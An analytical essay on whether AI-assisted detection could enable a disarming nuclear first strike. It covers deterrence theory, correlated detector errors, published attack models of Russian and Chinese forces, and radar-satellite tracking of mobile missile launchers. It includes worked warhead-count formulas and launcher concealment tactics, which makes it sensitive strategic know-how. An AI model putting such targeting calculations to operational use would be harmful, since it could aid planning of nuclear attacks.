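Attackers who cannot be sure that their detectors work may be less willing to attack, in which case opacity would help deterrence. Wu builds a theory of Chinese strategy on this idea. He calls the probability that an attacker will suffer retaliation "first-strike uncertainty," a term the political scientist Devin Hagerty had applied to India and Pakistan. When Wu wrote, China had about 240 warheads, stored most of them away from their missiles, and could not be sure that any would survive a surprise attack. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw China's early nuclear programme, wanted only a "rudimentary means of counter strike," which Wu takes to mean that retaliation should be possible but need not be certain. In Wu's account, China relies on uncertainty to manage with fewer weapons, whereas the United States builds more to overcome it.

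Wu's later study, *Living with Uncertainty*, provides some evidence for this. It modelled attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that in each case Chinese retaliation was far from assured. Neither country attacked. This may show that modest doubt is enough to deter an attack, or that neither country had anything to gain from a nuclear war with China in those years.

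Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance," from another chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, offers related support. A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war over a small territory may not be believed, since the war would destroy his own country too. But he can credibly take steps, such as fighting a limited war, that create a risk neither side fully controls, because accidents, false alarms or panic could lead to nuclear war. A one-in-twenty risk may still deter the opponent, and if it does not, the leader has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding catastrophe.

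Schelling and Wu both argue that a small chance of disaster can deter, though for Schelling the disaster is a war that escapes control and for Wu it is a disarming strike that fails. Schelling's argument also applies to faulty warning software. A rival might behave more cautiously in a crisis if it thought the other side's system could mistake an exercise for an attack. But that caution would depend on a real chance of accidental war, which both countries would face in every crisis.

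The case against relying on doubt is that doubt deters only an attacker who has it. Wu accepts that an attacker's uncertainty can be too low to deter. The Soviet Union threatened China with nuclear attack in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. Wu concludes that Moscow and Washington did not begin to credit China with some ability to retaliate until the mid-1970s, after it had deployed the DF-3, a mobile missile with a longer range. Both governments acted on their own estimates of China's force, and a detector's output could change such estimates substantially.

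In Tan's formula, the gain needed to justify a first strike falls as the chance of complete success rises. With the costs used earlier, the gain must be about 176 if that chance is 37 per cent, but only about 2 if it is 99 per cent. A leader who believes the chance is 99 per cent when it is 37 per cent could start a war over a minor aim and would then have a 63 per cent chance of suffering retaliation.

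Doubts about a system may also never reach the leader. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States restricts its most secret military programs to small groups. Even in classified war games, many participants are told nothing about how such a capability works and must trust that it will perform. One American war gamer called these capabilities "magic pixie dust." The engineers who built a detector may know that they never tested it in snow, while the president hears only that it is 99 per cent accurate. An attacker's doubt therefore gives a defender little protection unless the attacker's military tests its systems honestly and reports their limits to its leader, which the defender cannot check.

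### One hundred launchers and one shared mistake

Even an accurate figure for each launcher doesn't show how likely the detector's errors are to occur together. Suppose an attack guided by a detector has a 0.99 probability of destroying each of 100 launchers. If the errors are independent, so that missing one launcher doesn't change the chance of missing another, the chance of destroying all 100 is the 37 per cent worked out earlier. If the errors are fully shared, the detector either works on every launcher or fails on every launcher, so the attack destroys all of them with probability 0.99 and none of them with probability 0.01.

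| | Errors independent | Errors fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of survivors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none survive | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that one to five survive | 63% | 0% |
| Chance that more than five survive | about 0.05% | 1% |
| Gain that would justify an attack | about 176 | about 2 |

The expected number of surviving missiles is the same in both cases, so a planner who looked only at averages would see no difference. Shared errors would make the attack much more tempting to a leader who could not accept even one nuclear explosion. But a leader who could accept a few explosions, though not the destruction of the country, should prefer independent errors, because shared errors carry a 1 per cent chance of facing all 100 missiles. The last row of the table makes the shared case look too attractive because Tan's formula treats retaliation by one missile and by a hundred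 as equally bad.

Learned detectors tend to share errors because the attacker would probably run copies of the same network on every image. If the training data contained no launchers under a certain kind of netting, every copy has the same gap, which the defender can exploit by issuing that netting to all its crews. Human analysts would also make mistakes, but their habits and experience differ, so they would be less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

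Using several different detectors may not solve this problem for an attacker. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that similar models may make similar errors on the same input. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between language models even when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so improving each detector may make the detectors' errors more alike.

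*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether language models answer more accurately by majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. But these were language models answering multiple-choice questions, and a radar detector and a program that sorts radio signals should have much less in common. Other causes of failure, such as a missile breaking down in flight, are mostly independent. The results of real attacks would therefore fall between the two columns. If half of the 1 per cent failure rate came from a shared error and half from independent ones, the attack would destroy every launcher about 60 per cent of the time.

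Shared errors also make the 0.99 figure harder to trust, because a detector with a perfect record may still miss every launcher at once. Suppose the attacker's detector finds all 100 launchers during one exercise. If errors are independent, this counts as 100 successful tests, and the attacker can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. If errors are fully shared, it counts as only one test, and the error rate could be as high as 95 per cent at the same level of confidence.

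Building more launchers would no longer protect the defender much. Doubling the force to 200 cuts the chance of losing everything from 37 to 13 per cent if the detector's errors are independent, but leaves it at 99 per cent if they are shared. Dividing the force between two ways of hiding, each with its own 1 per cent chance of defeating the detector, lowers it only to 98 per cent. A new kind of netting with an even chance of defeating the detector would help far more, since the whole force would then survive half the time. The defender has good reason to hide such netting until a war, but like secret decoys, it cannot deter an attacker that does not know about it.

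### Why neither side can show what it has

Green and Long use the term "clandestine capabilities" for capabilities that may stop working once an opponent learns about them. A tank remains useful after the enemy has seen it, but a secret way of finding submarines may not. In the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. A spy ring then revealed the tracking to Moscow, and the United States took years to recover some of the ability.

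A state with a good launcher detector would have the same three choices. It could say nothing, and the detector would have no political effect. It could announce the detector without proof, and its rival might not believe it. Or it could prove the claim, for example by sending the rival photographs of the rival's hidden launchers, but the rival would then move the launchers and hide them differently. Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to show a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when the opponent may be unable to counter it. Netting and decoys are fairly cheap ways to counter a detector, which favours secrecy. But the owner may be able to retrain the detector quickly if it can get images of the new camouflage, so it might sometimes risk revealing what the detector can do.

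Deception can partly solve this problem. Green and Long describe how, in the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can also reveal just enough to make a competitor spend money on defences against something it only partly understands. Doing this with a capability that threatens a nuclear-armed rival's launchers would be riskier, because the rival might respond by raising its alert level.

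The submarine case gives some reason for calm. Soviet leaders did not fear a danger they did not know about, and when they learned of it, they improved their submarines instead of going to war. But a defender today can read public predictions that AI will find its launchers, and may fear a detector its rival has never built.

The rival would find it very hard to correct that fear. Inspectors could examine one program but could not rule out another on a different computer, and a thorough inspection of a real detector would show the defender how to beat it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using safeguards built into AI hardware to assure states that a rival's AI development will not undermine their nuclear deterrents. Such safeguards would have to distinguish a launcher detector from ordinary image software. That may be difficult,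 because a program that finds trucks for a customs service might need only some more training to find missile launchers.

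## Calculations of a disarming strike

Tan's formula for when a first strike looks worthwhile depends on *p*, the attacker's chance of complete success. No war has provided a value for *p*, so analysts estimate it with attack models that combine public information about each side's weapons with assumptions about how the attack would begin.

### How an attack model works

The analyst lists the defender's nuclear weapons and decides where each would be when the attack began, which depends on the alert level. On normal alert, most mobile launchers sit in garrisons and many submarines are in port, at places the attacker knows. On high alert, most of them have dispersed. Suppose an attacker could destroy 90 per cent of the launchers in garrison but only 30 per cent of those in the field. Out of 100 launchers, 16 would survive if 90 were in garrison, and 64 if only ten were.

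Each target then needs a probability of destruction. For a silo, this depends on the reliability and accuracy of the attacking missile, the power of its warhead and the strength of the silo. If *k* is the chance that one warhead destroys its silo, and the attacker aims *n* warheads at each of *N* silos, the expected number of survivors is:

*N*(1 − *k*)ⁿ

For mobile launchers, the analyst also needs *d*, the chance that the attacker knows where a launcher is when the warheads arrive. The expected number of survivors becomes:

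*N*[1 − *d*(1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ)]

With *k* = 0.8 and two warheads per target, four out of 100 silos survive. With the same weapons and *d* = 0.5, 52 out of 100 launchers survive. Aiming more warheads at the same points could never reduce the number of surviving launchers below 50, because half of the points are wrong. Extra warheads can make up for poor accuracy, but they make up for poor detection only if the attacker has enough of them to bombard whole areas.

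Finally, the analyst multiplies the surviving missiles by the number of warheads on each and by the chance that each warhead works.

### American attacks on silos and mobile missiles

In *The End of MAD?* (mutual assured destruction), Lieber and Press (2006) used a simple model to argue that the United States was on the verge of "nuclear primacy" and could conceivably disarm both Russia and China of their long-range weapons. They argued that the American arsenal had steadily improved while Russia's had sharply eroded and China's had modernised very slowly. The result depended heavily on Russia's alert level. They thought an attack on an alerted Russian force would probably fail, but a surprise attack in peacetime had a reasonable chance of success.

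In *Open to question*, Podvig (2006) objected that Lieber and Press had made questionable assumptions about the state of Russia's forces. In *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, the physicist von Hippel (2017) questioned the scenario of a surprise attack. He quoted William Perry, a former US defence secretary, who said that the real danger in the Cold War was always that the two sides would blunder into a nuclear war. If a war began that way, Russia would probably have alerted its forces already, and Lieber and Press expected an attack on alerted forces to fail.

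In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that technology was making it harder for states in general to hide and protect their arsenals. Von Hippel thought Lieber and Press had become more cautious about Russia and China, perhaps because Russia was keeping more of its submarines at sea and more of its mobile missiles in the field.

*The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, a shorter version of the argument, estimates that the best American land-based warhead of 1985 had a 54 per cent chance of destroying a Soviet silo, and a submarine-launched warhead less than a 10 per cent chance. By 2018 the chances had risen to about 75 per cent for land-based warheads and 80 per cent for submarine-launched ones. Two land-based warheads aimed at each of 200 silos would have left 42 silos intact in 1985, while a comparable strike in 2018 could have destroyed them all.

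The formula for silos reproduces the 1985 result, since 200 × 0.46² is about 42. But for 2018 it gives about 13 survivors with land-based warheads and eight with submarine-launched ones. The claim that none would survive must therefore depend on something more than two independent shots at each silo. One possibility Lieber and Press describe is that crews can detect a missile failure and reassign its target to a reserve missile within minutes. They do not know whether American war plans make full use of this. Their estimates also vary. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their 2017 policy brief for the Belfer Center, gives the submarine-launched warhead a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, which would leave two silos instead of eight.

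An attacker could also aim more warheads at each silo, but for decades planners thought this would achieve little because of "fratricide", in which one attacking warhead destroys another. Warheads have to arrive at least three to five seconds apart to avoid each other's blast and radiation. Six to eight seconds after a detonation near the ground, a dust cloud forms that can destroy any warhead flying through it, and the heavier particles take about 20 minutes to settle. Only about two warheads could therefore arrive before the cloud formed. If the first exploded too far away to destroy the silo, its dust would protect the silo from the third and fourth. Lieber and Press argue that modern warheads almost always either hit or malfunction, and that a warhead that malfunctions usually raises no dust over the target.

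A new fuse also adjusts the height of the explosion when a warhead is about to land short or long. By their estimate, the fuse alone more than doubled the ability of American submarines to destroy hardened targets. Greater accuracy also allows the use of smaller warheads that explode high enough to avoid most fallout. Leaders might be more willing to consider an attack that would kill far fewer civilians. Better guidance and fuses made silos more vulnerable long before anyone could have used modern machine learning to find missiles.

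Lieber and Press found concealment much harder to model. They estimated the share of North Korea's road network that radar satellites and drones could watch, and concluded that hiding there was no longer reliable. But they acknowledge in a footnote, as Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88*, that the result does not apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China.

In a letter, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology accepted the calculations about silos but thought they mattered little. Planners had known for decades that silos were vulnerable, and states had put missiles on submarines and trucks partly for that reason. They also objected that Lieber and Press listed only the trends that help the searching side, without asking how the hiding side would respond. Lieber and Press replied that rich countries could probably keep their forces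 safe, but that mobile missile crews now had a much harder job because they had to time their movements around radar satellites and look out for hidden ground sensors.

### The dispute over submarines

Lieber and Press offered no calculation of how an attacker could find American missile submarines. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas argued that this left the claim of a new era without a valid technical basis for the American arsenal. During the Cold War, better listening equipment and data processing helped the United States track Soviet submarines, and Lieber and Press assumed that further advances would help submarine hunters again. Snyder and Pelopidas replied that this assumption took the conclusion for granted and ignored physical limits.

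They said that any serious assessment should start with the greatest distance at which an enemy could hear an American submarine. Neither Lieber and Press nor their most detailed source had estimated it. The submarines' exact noise level is secret, but a public estimate from the 1980s put it at 90 to 110 decibels for the Ohio class, which the United States still uses. (Underwater decibels are not comparable with those in air.) Because a sensor covers a circle around itself, an attacker would need four times as many sensors to cover the same area if the range were halved.

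Lieber and Press had answered a similar objection from Saperstein in March 2018. They said that the United States had at times followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, so submarines were not inherently safe. New American submarines would also have to evade whatever sensors Russia and China developed over the next 30 to 40 years, and Russian and Chinese submarines faced an even harder task because the United States led in undersea warfare. Their reply is a good reason not to assume that submarines will always be safe, but it does not supply the missing range. Ludvik seems right that the 2017 article shows how vulnerable submarines once were and might become, but not how vulnerable they are now. *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'* (Sanchez, 2026) found that AI could improve the processing of sound from passive sonar, but only gradually.

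### China's forces on normal and high alert

Wu's 2020 model found Chinese retaliation far from assured. In the model, China responds to a crisis by moving its mobile missiles from their garrisons to underground sites, which gives the attacker several chances to detect them. Wu thinks China accepted this weakness because its leaders trusted the taboo against using nuclear weapons and cared more about political control of their missiles than about survivability. In a summary of the work, Wu (2019) called it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity.

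The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, has since applied Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and a hypothetical Chinese force in 2035. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* was prompted by attacks on Iranian missile launchers and Russian bombers in 2025. It concludes that China should not currently expect any of its silos to survive an American nuclear attack. Even if China loaded all its new silo fields with armed missiles over the next decade, no more than two or three missiles would survive. (A note to the calculation says that only half of the 2035 missiles would have warheads fitted in peacetime, so it is not clear which case the figure describes.)

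The alert level matters more for mobile missiles. Their garrisons are fixed and highly vulnerable, so on normal alert very few would survive in either year unless China changed how it disperses them. Considerably more would survive on high alert. Even so, CSIS estimates that an American attack in the 2030s could leave China at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads, out of a force considerably larger than today's. The estimate assumes that American sensors keep improving and that many Chinese warheads would fail.

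CSIS also discounts China's other forces. It expects American and allied navies to confine China's noisy submarines to waters from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States, and it considers China's current bombers inadequate for the task. It assumes that China would not launch its silo missiles on warning, before the American warheads arrived. If China did, many of those warheads would hit empty silos. CSIS doubts that China can rely on launching on warning yet, because it has only three early-warning satellites, but the assumption will weaken if China adds more.

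CSIS still thinks it would be dangerous for the United States to try to exploit this advantage, mainly because of Russia. If Washington kept half of its 1,770 deployed warheads in reserve to deter Moscow, an attack on China would use up too many of the other 885. China is building about 350 new silos, and using two warheads on each would take 700, leaving 185 for all of China's mobile launchers, older silos, submarine ports and command posts. The new silos therefore help protect China's mobile missiles even if every silo is destroyed.

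The United States would have to make up the difference with conventional weapons. CSIS points out that a war with China might already have used up many US cruise missiles, which in any case lack the range to reach silo fields deep inland. Aircraft and drones could wait above an area for a launcher to appear, but only if the United States controlled the air, which it might not. If the attack went as well as CSIS expects, China could still fire up to 30 warheads, each with a yield of 425 kilotons, far more than that of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

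### What better software would change

In models like these, AI affects the result mainly by changing the chance of finding and identifying each launcher. Suppose an attacker has a 0.95 chance of detecting a launcher, a 0.95 chance of identifying it correctly, a 0.90 chance that it is still there when the weapon arrives, and a 0.95 chance that the weapon destroys it. The chance of destroying one launcher is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.77, so about 23 out of 100 launchers survive. If better software raises the first two chances to 0.99, about 16 survive. Even perfect detection and identification would leave 14 or 15, because some launchers would have moved and some weapons would fail.

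The table compares this with other improvements, starting from the same four figures.

| Improvement | Chance of destroying each launcher | Survivors out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 23 |
| Second warhead at each location | 81% | 19 |
| Detection and identification at 0.99 | 84% | 16 |
| Launcher still there at 0.99 | 85% | 15 |
| Detection, identification and launcher still there at 0.99 | 92% | 8 |
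| All four at 0.99 | 96% | 4 |

Better recognition software would help this attacker more than doubling its warheads would. But knowing where the launcher will be when the weapon arrives helps slightly more than both improvements in recognition together. An attacker whose software could also predict movements might cut the number of surviving launchers from 23 to 8, a large gain for damage limitation but still far from a disarming strike. Even if all four probabilities were 0.99, the attacker would have less than a 2 per cent chance of destroying every launcher.

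Speed matters even more if the attacker has to bombard the whole area that a launcher could have reached, which was about 1,260 square kilometres in the earlier example of a half-hour delay. If one warhead can disable any launcher within five kilometres, covering that area takes at least 16 warheads, so the 185 left after targeting the silos would be enough for only 11 launchers. With a 15-minute delay, each launcher would take at least four warheads, and the same 185 would be enough for 46 launchers. Faster image analysis could provide only part of this reduction in delay, because the missile's flight also takes time. To shorten the flight, the attacker would have to fire from closer, as submarines can.

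### Guessed inputs and unacceptable damage

The inputs to all these calculations are partly guesses, and small errors in them add up. If each of the four chances in the example were five percentage points lower, 38 launchers would survive instead of 23, and if each were five points higher, five would survive. That range of 33 launchers is much larger than the effect of better recognition software, which would reduce the number of survivors by seven. Probably nobody knows the real detection figures to within five points, because there has been no wartime dispersal to test them on.

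Lieber and Press say their model leaves out the attacker's skill, the quality of its intelligence and the possibility of launch on warning. They think it is more useful for showing trends than for measuring how vulnerable a particular arsenal is at a given time. This is reasonable, since the rise from 54 to 75 or 80 per cent against silos is large enough to matter even if each figure is somewhat wrong. The figure of 22 Chinese launchers is less reliable because it depends on detection probabilities from a 2020 study and on guesses about sensors and forces a decade from now.

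The results are also averages. In the example with better software, an average of 16 launchers survive, but chance alone would usually put the number between about 9 and 23. That range holds only if each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. Errors that affect many launchers at once would make it far wider.

No attack model can determine how much damage a leader would find unacceptable. In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (2007), a set of letters about Lieber and Press's first article, the political scientist Tom Sauer argued that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough to deter. He could hardly imagine a threat to American interests serious enough to risk the certain loss of a major city, so he thought it made little difference whether Russia or China could retaliate with one warhead or a hundred. CSIS agrees that 30 Chinese warheads would be devastating, but notes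 that advocates of better missile defence hope to intercept attacks of about that size. If defences could do that, the number of surviving warheads would matter a great deal.

The historical record weakly supports Sauer. Ludvik notes that great powers have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear arsenals but have never carried one out in a crisis, even when the arsenal's survivability was doubtful. His reasons include the small state's conventional forces, its allies, its geography and norms against such attacks. Of these factors, attack models usually include only geography. But there are few cases, and leaders in past crises did not have the weapons and sensors that Lieber and Press describe.

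Publishing such calculations can also change what states believe about their own forces. Von Hippel worried that claims of American primacy would encourage officials in Moscow and Beijing who already assumed the worst, and make a false alarm in Russia's warning system seem more credible. He noted that in 1961 the Kennedy administration let the Soviet Union know that American satellites had shown how far behind it was in intercontinental missiles. In von Hippel's account, this drove the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to secretly send shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which led to the crisis of 1962.

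## Studies of satellite coverage against mobile missiles

Researchers who modelled attacks largely had to guess the chance of detecting a mobile launcher. Others have tried to calculate it from satellite orbits, the physics of radar and the roads that launchers use. They agree in their main published studies that even 21 radar satellites could not follow a launcher continuously. These studies mostly leave out drones, spies and intercepted messages, which an attacker would also use.

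### What each sensor can see

An optical satellite needs enough resolution to show a launcher's shape. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, estimated from photographs that the vehicle for China's DF-31 missile was 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. The French SPOT satellites of the late 1980s had a resolution of 10 metres, so the vehicle would have been less than two pixels long in their images. The commercial SkySat satellites described by Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, have a resolution of half a metre, so the vehicle would be about 36 pixels long and five wide. A SkySat costs less than $5 million to build, compared with $200 million for a SPOT. Infrared cameras work in the dark, but heavy cloud blocks them as it does ordinary cameras. By 2007, Chinese crews also had netting that distorted a launcher's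 heat signature.

Synthetic-aperture radar works in darkness and through cloud. It combines echoes from many points along the satellite's path into one detailed image, a method that works much better for a parked launcher than a moving one. The Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007) explains that the images are harder to interpret than photographs and that heavy rain or snow makes them worse. Hills and buildings block radar, and so do trees at the wavelengths Li considered, which were a few centimetres.

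Moving-target radar detects motion rather than shape. If a truck is driving towards or away from the satellite, its echo returns at a slightly different frequency from the echo of the ground around it. A computer can pick out these echoes and mark them as dots on a map. This lets the radar search a large area, but a dot doesn't show whether the vehicle is a missile launcher or a timber lorry, and it vanishes when the vehicle stops. An attacker would therefore need to switch between moving-target radar, to follow the launcher, and imaging radar, to check what it is and where it has parked.

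Signals interception can locate a launcher in any weather if the launcher transmits by radio. Crews can defeat it by keeping radio silence, since they can receive orders without transmitting and can use buried cables at prepared sites. People around the launcher may be less careful, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* lists mobile phones, security cameras, hacked computers and informers as other ways to follow a missile unit.

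Drones can film a road for hours from close by, if air defences don't shoot them down. A drone can film from outside the border instead, but then hills get in the way. From 15 kilometres up and 200 kilometres away, its line of sight meets the ground at only about three degrees.

### How many radar satellites

In the mid-2000s the US Air Force and American intelligence agencies were planning a system called Space Radar, which would have taken radar images and detected moving vehicles from low orbit. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for the US Congress, modelled versions with five, nine and 21 satellites and used North Korea as its main test case. The average wait for a requested image with one-metre resolution would be about 45 minutes with five satellites and less than seven minutes with 21.

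Moving vehicles were a harder problem because the ground itself moves at about 24,000 kilometres an hour relative to a satellite, and the radar has to pick out a truck moving slightly faster or slower than that. With the smaller of the two antennas the office considered, the software would have to perform close to its theoretical best to detect anything slower than about 32 kilometres an hour. Coverage would also have substantial gaps. The office concluded that all the versions it studied would be impractical for tracking individual vehicles. They would have cost between $25 billion and more than $90 billion over 20 years, in 2007 dollars. The Pentagon cancelled Space Radar in 2008.

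Li studied a similar system over China under more favourable assumptions. His 21 satellites orbited at 1,000 kilometres and could detect vehicles moving as slowly as 2.4 kilometres an hour. Each could observe a given place for about 13 minutes before another took over. Together they provided about 96 per cent coverage, which would leave an average place unobserved for nearly an hour a day.

Li then worked out how a crew could hide from a passing satellite. If a launcher drives three metres from a row of 10-metre-high buildings, they block the radar until the satellite is 51 degrees above the horizon. Above 70 degrees, the echo from the ground is so strong that the radar cannot detect moving targets. Li put the chance of detection on such a street at less than one in four, and at almost zero on a road lined with trees.

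The radar also loses a vehicle that drives at right angles to its line of sight, because the vehicle is then moving neither towards the satellite nor away from it. At 20 kilometres an hour, a launcher on a straight road could disappear for 36 to 100 seconds and travel up to 560 metres. Almost every turn also hides the launcher briefly. On an empty road the radar can find it again, but after a busy junction there may be several dots that could be the launcher.

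China could also enclose the launcher in a flat-sided metal box that reflects most of the radar signal away from the satellite. This would reduce the launcher's radar cross-section, a measure of how large an object appears to radar. The radar would then have to be closer to detect the launcher, so each satellite would cover less ground. Li calculated how many satellites would be needed for the same coverage.

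| Radar cross-section of the launcher | Maximum detection range | Satellites needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m² (no box) | 2,800 km | 21 |
| 2 m² | 1,970 km | 50 |
| 0.2 m² | 1,310 km | 200 |
| 0.01 m² (theoretical limit) | 1,033 km | 2,139 |

A more powerful radar would reduce these numbers but make each satellite more expensive. Li concluded that the system could not track Chinese missiles persistently if China took simple countermeasures. He also worried that if Chinese leaders believed it could, China might start moving its missiles with nuclear warheads attached, which would increase the risk of accidents.

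The most detailed simulation is by Thomas MacDonald, who also co-wrote the letter criticising Lieber and Press. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, he designed a set of radar satellite constellations and ran repeated random trials to estimate how often each would detect launchers. He then modelled how uncertain an attacker would be about the launchers' positions and planned nuclear strikes to cover the possible locations. Tracking the launchers would require at least 50 satellites, depending on conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Countermeasures that were cheap or already available could still defeat the system.

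The table compares these results with commercial optical satellites.

| Satellites | Target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 21 SkySats, in orbit in 2024 | Any one place | Six visits a day, or one every four hours on average |
| Planned SkySat successors | Any one place | Up to 30 visits a day, or one every 48 minutes |
| Five radar satellites (Congressional Budget Office) | Mainly North Korea | Average wait of 45 minutes for an image |
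| 21 radar satellites (Congressional Budget Office) | Mainly North Korea | Average wait of under seven minutes for an image |
| 21 radar satellites (Li) | China | 96 per cent, if nothing blocks the view |
| 50 or more radar satellites (MacDonald) | A major or lesser nuclear power | Enough for tracking, before countermeasures |

Launching 50 satellites is no longer difficult. Fetter and Sankaran report that SpaceX had more than 5,800 working communication satellites in April 2024, and that launch costs had fallen from about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500 on the Falcon Heavy rocket. China had launched more than 400 satellites in two years as part of an effort to improve military surveillance and targeting. However, communication satellites do not track trucks, and radar satellites need large antennas and a lot of power. Pimpale (2026) reports in *An AI Capabilities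 Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the United States is pursuing a new radar constellation and will launch the first satellite in 2028.

### Moving between satellite passes

Satellite coverage of 96 per cent still leaves gaps that matter a great deal because launcher crews can predict them. The Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021), a research proposal with tentative findings, describes how a crew could drive only during these gaps and hide the rest of the time. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher could travel about 13 kilometres in a 20-minute gap. After three such gaps, it could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of where the attacker last saw it.

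The attacker can also learn from images that show no vehicles. If a radar covers a road throughout one pass and detects no vehicle, the launcher probably did not use that road during the pass. The proposal treats the attacker's knowledge as a map of probabilities that becomes more precise with each image and less precise with each gap in coverage. A good tracking system has to improve the map faster than the launchers' movements degrade it, for every launcher at once and possibly for weeks before an attack.

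MacDonald argued in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023) that other scholars vastly underestimate this difficulty because they implicitly assume that crews operate their missiles badly. He thinks simple changes in how crews operate are enough to keep mobile missiles safe today. But moving only during gaps in satellite coverage becomes harder as more states and companies launch satellites, because a crew has to avoid every satellite whose images the attacker can get. Li noted that satellites can also change their orbits slightly, which makes their passes harder to predict. A crew also has to stop to fire, and in one Chinese exercise he cites, preparing the launch took about half an hour.

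### Half an hour of driving

In the earlier example, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour during a missile's 30-minute flight could end up anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. Li assumed that a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher within 2.9 kilometres, a more cautious figure than the five kilometres used in that example. Covering the circle would take about 76 such warheads, allowing for overlap.

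Roads reduce this number, because a vehicle of more than 50 tonnes cannot drive just anywhere. If *ρ* is the length of road per square kilometre, *v* the launcher's speed, *t* the time since the attacker last saw it and *r* the distance at which a warhead destroys it, the number of warheads needed to cover all the roads in the circle is:

*n* = *ρ*π(*vt*)² / 2*r*

Li used a Chinese average of 0.17 kilometres of road per square kilometre. At that density, the circle contains about 214 kilometres of road, and 37 warheads are enough. The true number is probably lower because roads bend. If the launcher has to drive 1.3 kilometres for each kilometre of distance it gains, it can get only about 15 kilometres away, and the attacker needs 22 warheads. On a single road without junctions, seven would be enough. A careful crew would therefore choose an area with many junctions.

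An attacker hunting one launcher could fire as soon as it received an image, but an attacker hunting 100 would have to fire at all of them at once, relying on some images nearly as old as the longest gap in coverage. The table applies the formula to images of different ages. The 14-minute flight time is Li's figure for a submarine-launched missile fired from 4,000 kilometres away.

| Age of last image at launch | Missile flight time | Distance the launcher could drive | Roads in the circle | Warheads per launcher |
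|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 30 minutes | 180 km | 17,300 km | about 3,000 |
| 45 minutes | 30 minutes | 50 km | 1,340 km | about 230 |
| 7 minutes | 30 minutes | 25 km | 325 km | about 57 |
| None (continuous tracking) | 30 minutes | 20 km | 214 km | about 37 |
| 7 minutes | 14 minutes | 14 km | 105 km | about 18 |
| None (continuous tracking) | 14 minutes | 9 km | 47 km | about 8 |

An attacker with images every four hours would need more warheads against one launcher than the United States has deployed in total, but with continuous tracking and submarine-launched missiles it would need only eight. Li therefore thought the United States could destroy all 20 mobile missiles he expected China to have, provided it knew where they were when it fired. China's force has grown since then, and the 185 American warheads that would be left after an attack on China's silos would be enough for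 only 23 launchers at eight warheads each.

Continuous tracking cannot further reduce the number of warheads needed unless the attacker can redirect the weapon in flight. An ordinary ballistic warhead cannot change course after the missile releases it, so the attacker would need a manoeuvring weapon and a data link that kept working during a nuclear war. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher takes a little over four minutes to drive 2.9 kilometres. One nuclear warhead would therefore be enough if it received a new position within the last four minutes and could still steer there. A conventional warhead that had to explode within 50 metres of the launcher would need an update in the last five seconds, so in practice it would have to carry its own sensor.

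### North Korea, China and Russia

A country's size has little effect on how often satellites can revisit a given place in it, because satellites in low orbit circle the whole Earth. A constellation that often passes over North Korea passes just as often over places in China at the same latitude. But the attacker has far more ground to search in China and far more trucks to rule out. The figures below are approximate, and the last column assumes that roads are spread evenly across each country.

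| Country | Area | Roads | Roads within 20 km of a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 120,000 km² | 25,000 km | 260 km |
| China | 9.6 million km² | 5.4 million km | 710 km |
| Russia | 17 million km² | 1.3 million km | 95 km |

North Korea is the easiest of the three to watch. Few of its roads are paved, its air defences are older than those of Russia and China, and American and South Korean drones might be able to operate overhead in a war. Lieber and Press could therefore argue that hiding missiles there was no longer reliable. Mountains and tunnels are the country's main protection, and they are also why a drone on the South Korean side of the border could not replace one flying directly above the roads.

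China has much more room, and Li's figure for its road density came from a survey published in 2002. The official average is now about three times as high because China has built many roads and begun to count village roads. At that density, bombing the whole circle takes fewer warheads than bombing along every road, and the number of submarine-missile warheads needed rises from eight to 16. Many launch areas, though, are in mountains with fewer roads than average. China's underground sites hide launchers from satellites, but their tunnel entrances don't move. CSIS says the United States has shown it can attack deeply buried sites with conventional weapons and block access to them. A launcher inside might survive but be unable to get out.

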